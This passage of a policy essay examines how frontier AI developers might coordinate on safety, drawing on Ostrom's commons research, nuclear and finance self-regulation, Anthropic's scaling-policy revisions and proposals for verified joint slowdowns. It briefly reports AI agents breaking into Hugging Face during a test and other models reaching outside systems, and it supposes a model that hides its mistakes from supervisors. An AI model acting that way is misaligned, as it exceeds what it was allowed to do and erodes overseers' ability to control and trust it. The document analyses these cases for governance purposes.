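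Current American proposals have other aims. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons for taxing AI: to charge for harm, to help people who lose out, and to pay for oversight. It describes a bill that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. This would share the gains from AI, but a careless company would owe as much as a careful one of the same value. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes into account the energy data centres use, which is easier to measure than misalignment.

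Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, but it deters catastrophes poorly because a company cannot pay more than it has. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, discusses a proposal to address this by having courts impose punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. If it also has a 5% chance of a near miss, damages of $20 billion for each one would add the same $1 billion to its expected costs. Thomas objects that legislatures and courts would first have to define a near miss, and would do so too slowly.

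Insurance has similar limits. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government insures losses above that.

Tradable permits limit the total use of a resource and let companies trade the right to use it. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a cap on the compute for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would assess developers, and those with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of compute. For example, if two developers each held 40 permits, a careful one that needed half a permit per unit of compute could use 80 units, while a careless one that needed two permits per unit could use only 20.

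Such a cap would set the agreed limit that makes risk-taking a common-pool resource. But if evaluators underrate the danger a developer poses, that developer will be required to hold too few permits, and trading will not correct the mistake.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the calculations that companies perform when they run finished models. Companies could save or sell unused allowances, which would reward efficiency. This might reduce AI's electricity use, but it would not restrain a dangerous training run.

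### How farmers share water in Valencia

Users can also govern a resource themselves. One of Ostrom's main examples is the irrigated plain around Valencia, Spain, where rain is scarce and a farmer who takes water out of turn harms the neighbours. In 1435, 84 farmers on two of the canals met in a monastery and wrote down who had a right to water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what rule-breakers would pay. Farmers there were still meeting to revise their rules about 550 years later.

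Water rights belong to particular plots of land. When water is low, as it usually is, it reaches the farms in a fixed order. On their turn, farmers open a gate and take as much as their crops need, but may not waste any. A farmer who is not ready has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most need get water first.

The farmers on each canal elect its chief officer, who must farm land on the canal himself. He appoints guards called ditch-riders. Every Thursday, the chief officers of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral. They question the people involved, without lawyers, and decide at once. An officer takes no part in deciding cases that involve his own canal.

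Cheating is hard to hide because the next farmer in line is usually nearby, waiting for the water. Records of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 499 fines in 1486, most of them for no more than a few pennies. Ostrom estimated that Castellón's farmers had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water and that the books recorded about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would have been only about 3%.

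Ostrom thought that small fines worked better than large ones for people who usually obeyed. A farmer facing ruin might steal water once, and a harsh penalty would cause resentment. Getting caught already hurt the farmer's reputation somewhat. It also showed honest farmers that other thieves were likely to get caught, and that they were not fools to follow the rules.

### Eight principles and frontier AI

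Ostrom drew on this case and others in Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines to identify eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements shared. She called the list "still quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies and found that about two thirds supported the principles. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the eight.

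| Principle | What it requires | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know what the resource is and who may use it | Partly met |
| Rules that fit conditions | Limits suit the resource, and users contribute in line with what they take | Partly met |
| A say for those affected | Most people under the rules can help change them | Absent for most people |
| Monitoring | Users, or people answerable to them, check the resource and its use | Partly met |
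| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the seriousness of the offence | Partly met |
| Dispute resolution | Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | Absent |
| Right to organize | Governments let users make their own rules | Partly met |
| Nested levels | Small bodies work within larger ones | Partly met |

Frontier developers are fairly easy to identify, but the resource they share is harder to define. If the shared resource is the amount of catastrophic risk that society will accept, nobody has set that amount. No government can keep a newcomer in another country from becoming a frontier developer.

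Existing AI rules fit AI only loosely. A Valencian farmer's share of water rises and falls with the river, so no one has to rewrite the rules. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and officials have to revise that figure as training methods improve. The Act does place the heaviest duties on the largest developers, much as the Spanish farmers who receive the most water pay the highest fees.

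According to Garrido-Merchán, giving those affected a say in the rules is the principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company, where owners decide, and from a regulator, which follows a statute. Valencia's farmers made their own rules and lived with the results. AI companies write their own safety policies and a few governments write laws, but most of the people at risk have no vote on either.

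AI developers cannot observe their rivals directly, as a farmer can observe a neighbor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what one party might need to confirm about another, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests applied, and the amount of computing power in use. Companies disclose some of this information, and three laws now make some of that disclosure compulsory.

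| Law | Monitoring | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their safety framework, and developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
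| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American fines are tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Castellón's fines were tiny too, so size alone does not make the American ones useless. But in a typical year Castellón's guards dealt with about a third of the farmers over an offence, whereas the American laws rely heavily on companies to report on themselves.

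Mild penalties are also unsuitable where one offence could be disastrous. Ostrom gives the example of Shiwa, a Japanese village where a severe drought tempted people, including the guards, to break the dikes for water. All the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended. For the most dangerous AI experiments, this kind of prevention makes more sense than a small fine for a first offence.

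If one AI company accuses another of skipping a safety test, there is no specialised forum that can settle the dispute within a week, as the Valencian court could. The companies can form associations, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

Several levels of oversight already exist, from company safety teams to state, national and European authorities. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) recommends dividing the work among them. Developers would test and document their models, organisations that use AI would monitor it locally, and regulators would set standards and enforce them. Belfield's agency would add a binding global level, which does not yet exist.

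### Companies that police one another

The American nuclear industry shows that companies can sometimes monitor each other closely. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other power companies saw that an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Before the end of the year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. It grades each plant and reports the grade to the company's leaders. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs.

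A shared reputation like this can give AI companies a reason to cooperate, but the nuclear companies had two advantages. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by teaching each other to run plants safely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, also backed the institute and could close a plant that ignored the institute's advice.

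The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety together. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI had joined by April 2026. The forum coordinates its members' work on managing risk, but it has no legal authority over them, and a company that dislikes its recommendations can leave.

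Thomas wants Congress to give the forum that authority. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms. Every brokerage has to belong to it. The industry funds it through fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can change them.

Under his plan, any AI company above a certain size, measured by compute, revenue or research spending, would have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say. Small changes, such as an update to a safety test, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. Larger ones would go through public comment and take months. If a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, for example,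 its developer would have to submit further safety tests before releasing it. A developer that released the model anyway could face fines or a suspension of the model, and in extreme cases a ban on operating.

The plan would supply several things that Ostrom's principles call for and frontier AI lacks, including graduated sanctions and a place to appeal. Rivals would also have a motive to report cheats, as Valencia's farmers do. But Thomas goes too far when he says that because all companies would meet the same standard, none would lose by investing in safety. The standard would bind American companies, but foreign competitors could ignore it.

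Finance also shows how such a body can fail. A 1994 scandal revealed that share dealers had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profits high. The commission responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board. FINRA also failed to catch Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud. Thomas argues that a fraudster could hide less easily among a dozen AI companies than among thousands of brokers. But each of those companies would have far more influence over the body than a typical broker has over FINRA.

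Other plans are meant to reproduce the nuclear companies' shared fate. Thomas describes one in which AI companies could join private governing bodies in return for protection from lawsuits. If a body lost its government certification because one member was careless, every member would lose the protection. Companies would therefore want strict rules and careful partners. The threat would be weak in a body with only one or two members, and a company could still choose not to join.

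Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argues that voluntary schemes cannot replace regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies then announced a voluntary safety alliance. In Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch said the break-in should end "the illusion" that such initiatives can replace government oversight. He called for compulsory safety tests, independent audits, incident reports, and regulators with the power to remove dangerous systems.

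Thomas, writing before the break-in, accepted that purely voluntary promises fail because a competitor can undercut anyone who keeps them. But he argues against having the government write all the rules, because officials know too little about the models and move too slowly. He points out that even the European Union leaves its technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of people from industry. The nuclear record supports both sides. The meltdown at Three Mile Island happened at a plant that the government already regulated, but the companies' own institute has worked under a regulator that could punish them.

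### From one valley to the whole world

Ostrom deliberately studied small communities. Each case in her 1990 book involved 50 to 15,000 people in one country who depended heavily on a renewable resource. She left out cases where users could do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel to control prices.

Frontier developers are few enough to fit Ostrom's model, but much of the harm from any bad rules they agreed on would fall on outsiders, whereas Valencia's farmers would ruin their own crops. Thomas's plan therefore needs its independent directors and federal agency. AI also changes much faster than a canal, so developers may not have the generations that Ostrom's communities had to correct their mistakes.

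She later addressed the problem of scale in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009). She argued against waiting for a single global solution when households, companies, cities and countries could all start cutting emissions. In a polycentric system, many authorities act independently but adjust to one another within a general set of rules. Smaller groups often have their own reasons to act, since insulation lowers a family's heating bills and cleaner air lengthens city residents' lives. Others can also learn from their experiments.

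Large authorities can be badly wrong, too. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that cod were close to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own model, which scientists later found to be flawed, and by 1992 the cod had collapsed.

Some AI safety work has local benefits of this kind. A hospital that tests a diagnostic program protects its own patients, and other hospitals can copy the test. A state that collects reports of AI accidents can help other states recognise the same faults. Preventing a global catastrophe is different, because each authority can free ride on the others.

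Ostrom acknowledged that overlapping authorities may adopt inconsistent rules, free ride on each other's efforts, or rely on incompetent inspectors. She cites a study of 93 projects that earned credits for cutting emissions, in which most of the consultants who certified the cuts lacked the necessary knowledge. Some manufacturers produced HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, to collect credits for destroying it. The credits brought in more than €4.7 billion for work that should have cost about €100 million. A permit system that rewarded AI companies for good safety evaluations would tempt them to look for similar tricks.

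Strict rules can also drive an activity elsewhere, which Ostrom calls leakage. If a tenth of the emissions that a European law prevents reappear abroad, the climate still benefits from the other nine tenths. But if a similar law drives one reckless AI developer abroad, the danger of a global catastrophe may not fall at all. Ostrom never denied that climate change needed global policies as well as local ones, and global policies are needed even more when a single developer could create the danger.

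## Should one company hold back when its rivals do not?

Until binding rules cover every developer, each company decides for itself how careful to be. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promised in 2023 to stop building more dangerous AI if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, citing a collective action problem.

### The promise and its exception

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments. If a model became able to do a certain kind of harm, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need matching safeguards before going further, and would pause if they were not ready. As late as May 2025, the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate protection.

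The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how it grew. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then also press the US government to regulate.

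Suppose a rival with weak safeguards was a month away from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 wording would have required Anthropic to keep its own safeguards unless disaster was imminent, while the 2024 wording would have let it relax them because the rival's were weak.

### What changed in February 2026

When it released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the old version had worked. The old policy had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

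But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. The evidence turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The federal government had moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

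The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Only some of these are collective action problems. Unclear tests would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. If nobody knows how to build the strongest security, having every rival promise to build it would not solve the problem, although government help might.

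Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most at the threshold for automated research, which a company reaches when AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

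| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model | Run ambitious research projects on security | Make a strong case that even theft by a leading state would not make a catastrophe much more likely |
| Employees misuse a model | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour | Make a strong case that even the chief executive could not get significant help with causing a catastrophe |
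| The model has dangerous goals | Test its behaviour systematically and publish the findings | Make a strong case that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

Anthropic could finish all the work in its own plan and still have a model that failed the recommendations, because most of the plan consists of tasks, while the recommendations describe a result to achieve. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It weakened its promises about later, more dangerous models.

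### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July and sets out three situations. A "highly capable" model there means one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
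| All competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make a strong case for their safety | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list leaves out a close race with at least one careless rival, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about a race. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

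The second promise matches how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if everyone else does. But the promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence about all of its relevant competitors, so a single secretive one would be enough to release it.

Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged behind. It now starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If companies could see what their rivals were doing, the two approaches might produce similar safeguards. When they can't be sure, the old approach kept the strong safeguards, while the new one does not require them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so the starting point may matter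 more than the exceptions.

The first two promises may soon face a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US financial regulators it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

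### Reports in place of a pause

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover some models that only its own staff use, and give an overall judgement of the danger. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models pose much the same danger, it must explain how its rivals compare, what the public gains, and what it has done to promote regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

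Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. One was to build a system that could find more ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Williams and Freund value this openness but note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Outside review helps address this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

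The threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's public report put the increase at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97, according to Zinner. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Even so, a promise to pause at exactly 2 would have depended on a difference too small to measure reliably.

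### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic argues that because the total risk depends on every developer, an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

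The starting point is correct, but it shows only that a pause by one company is not enough. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless rivals have a 10% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9² = 20.6%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 19.0%.

A pause does harm only if it makes the rivals more dangerous, but in this example a small increase in their risk is enough to cancel the benefit. That would happen if each rival's risk rose from 10% to 10.9%, perhaps because the careful company no longer shared its safety research. If the pause instead shamed each rival into cutting its risk to 9.1%, the benefit would double.

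The result is different for a company that is no safer than its rivals. If three companies each carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 27.1%, and one company's departure lowers it to 19.0%. Each remaining rival's risk would have to rise to 14.6% to cancel that reduction. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest for a company that is much more careful than its rivals, and every company would like to believe that it is.

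Whether careless companies would set the pace depends on who pauses. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, the other two slow down somewhat when one nearly stops. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a pause by the leader might slow everyone a little. A pause by a company in fourth place would probably change very little.

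How much safety research a company loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops training new models can keep studying the ones it has. After a few years without new products, though, it might lack the money, staff and advanced models that the research requires.

A company's influence on its rivals is harder to judge. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because others want to compete for the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that admission as a reason not to race for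 first place. He argues that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

Nobody knows how governments would have responded to a pause. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. Anthropic answers that unclear test results make a weak case for asking others to act. A pause might still have been more persuasive than the tests, because a company gives up revenue only if it takes a danger seriously.

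The spread of the original policy is some evidence that one company can influence others by example. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund credit these frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so the policy's spread does not show that rivals would have copied a pause.

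Anthropic has since held back on its own. In November 2026, Amodei revealed that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead in half.

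Anthropic also delayed some releases until it had better filters against misuse, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It plans to try waiting two weeks after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

These delays show that a leading company can hold back for a while without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could stop for a year. It is too early to know whether anyone will follow. Amodei still rejects a full halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

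### Honesty and trust

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options once it could not meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the danger its models added. Or it could drop the promise and openly explain why, which they preferred to leaving in place a promise it would not honour.

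Anthropic could also have taken a middle course by promising a delay of fixed length, such as six weeks, whenever a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Its later conduct suggests it could have kept such a promise. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would not have depended on rivals, including a minimum level of spending or staff for Anthropic's safety goals.

They remain concerned that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Other companies may also use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return.

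Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the retreat from an implied promise to pause. He thinks the first policy was an early attempt at something new, and that people should have expected it to change fundamentally. He had hoped such policies would lead to regulation that bound everyone, but that plan no longer looked workable when governments showed little interest in slowing AI down to make it safe. His earlier writing had also proposed exceptions for reckless rivals.

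Critics reply that Anthropic's employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people chose jobs on that understanding. They argue that if a company can rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, it never made a commitment. Karnofsky has said he has seen few specific examples of people relying on the promise in this way.

The critics are right that Anthropic gave a misleading impression. A reader who saw "public commitment" in the summary would not have guessed that a footnote allowed for competition, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the misunderstanding. This matters for cooperation as well as for the company's reputation, because Anthropic's remaining promises can reassure rivals only if they believe it will keep them. Anthropic has just shown that it may revise a promise before its hardest test.

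If only rules for everyone can solve the problem, Williams and Freund write, Anthropic should campaign harder for them, and in early 2026 its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument required. Karnofsky had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". But what a leading company asks for affects how likely regulation is, so Anthropic could not treat the political climate as entirely outside its control.

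Amodei's November essay went further and called for federal laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He also wanted states to be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas. These proposals are much closer to what the company's argument implies.

### When everyone waits for everyone else

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

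OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, required the company to apply its own safeguards by default but allowed it to relax them if it confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception. However, if every company followed OpenAI's rule, all their safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

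Anthropic's newer approach has a different weakness. Suppose three companies each promise to adopt an expensive safeguard once they have strong evidence that the other two have adopted it. All three could keep their word forever without any of them adopting it, and each could truthfully blame the others. If all three instead started with the safeguard and promised to drop it only on strong evidence that a rival had done so, they could keep it indefinitely, though one careless newcomer could undo the arrangement.

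Anthropic's promise to copy a rival's better safeguard avoids this deadlock, because only one company has to act first. But the promise applies only when copying is no more burdensome than it was for the rival, and it does not require Anthropic to delay. It will probably help easy measures spread, but the collective action problem is worst for the most burdensome measures, which no company wants to adopt first.

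A developer makes a similar mistake when it points to the risks its rivals already take to justify going ahead. In the earlier example of ten developers that each run a 2% risk of catastrophe, any one of them can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points to the total risk. If all ten go ahead for that reason, the total risk is 18.3%.

Anthropic would prefer to have outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Without such bodies, the three companies in the example could still end the deadlock by all adopting the safeguard on the same day, but they would first have to agree on the day and on how to check that everyone had done it.

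## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down together?

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that the whole industry should develop AI more slowly. By early December they had agreed to outside audits and regular meetings, but not to any limit on how fast they develop AI.

### From June to September

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call openly for a coordinated way to pause, according to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Claude could not yet do this, but they warned that if it ever could, small flaws in one model might grow as it built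 the next, until people lost control.

Favaro and Clark wrote that if developers had a way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. A credible pause would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree in advance on what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers wondered whether Anthropic was stirring up hype, because it had filed confidential paperwork for a public share sale a week before the statement.

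In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Because it asked only for the tools, people who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could still sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

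That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems during testing. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

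*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. OpenAI's support was not a complete surprise, since *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had reported on its position three days earlier.

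Altman and Amodei meant different things by slowing down. Altman said that progress should be slower than it could be because monitoring and other safety work are costly (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A company can accept that cost on its own. Amodei also wanted a common limit on how fast AI advances, which works only if rivals all keep to it.

### How Amodei's plan would work

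Amodei's plan starts with every frontier developer giving independent evaluators, from organisations such as METR, almost the same access as its own employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require the same of them.

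The plan would make each company wait until the evaluators confirmed that it had aligned and safeguarded its model well enough. If they found that a new model hid its mistakes from the people supervising it, the company would have to correct the fault and let the evaluators check again, whether that took two weeks or six months. Delays would therefore depend on a judgement about safety rather than on a date or an amount of computing power. Companies and evaluators would need to agree beforehand on how much evidence was enough, or they would argue over every delay.

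Companies in democratic countries would next agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.

Democratic governments would also negotiate with authoritarian ones, above all China's. Huamani and Chan describe four possible agreements, which Amodei ranked from easiest to hardest:

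| Possible agreement | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Ban on the most dangerous uses | Forbid uses such as making biological weapons |
| Testing before release | Have models tested for biological and cyber risks, possibly through a global standards body |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Restrict how fast AI can develop better versions of itself |
| General slowdown or pause | Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development |

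He argued that a speed limit on self-improvement would require giving up relatively little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is only partly convincing. A country with slightly fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack, whereas a small lead in self-improving AI might keep growing.

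The federal laws that Amodei called for in November would put much of this plan into effect. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

### Would anyone notice a cheat?

Favaro and Clark thought that cheating on a pause would be tempting and hard to detect. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the equipment has many other uses. They wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that carried on while the others paused could take the lead.

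Inspections can change which game the companies are playing. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for its rival to start racing again, which leaves both with 4. Cheating is then worth, on average,

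12(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 12 − 8*q*.

If inspectors caught more than 25% of cheats, a company could expect less from cheating than the 10 it gets when both slow down, so even mediocre inspections would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 12, inspectors would have to catch more than 62.5% of cheats.

A company would struggle to hide a large project from evaluators who had badges and laptops and worked in the same building, but the evaluators would be less likely to find a project at a site they had never heard of. Huamani and Chan also report doubts about how independent the evaluators would be. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until the companies settled and published their commitments, audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

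Rivals also have reason to want more than each other's promises to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A competitor that believed this report would be unwise to slow down on OpenAI's word alone.

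Favaro and Clark took some hope from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. But they noted that such arrangements took decades to build, and that AI developers have less time than that.

### China and open models

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed by more, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

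Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies cut their speed by a quarter and the Chinese ones do not slow down, the lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after three years. If the American companies cut their speed by half, it disappears after 18 months. Either way, the total delay is nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. A longer delay would need a longer lead or China's cooperation.

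This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. If Chinese developers learn from American models, a slowdown in America would slow them too.

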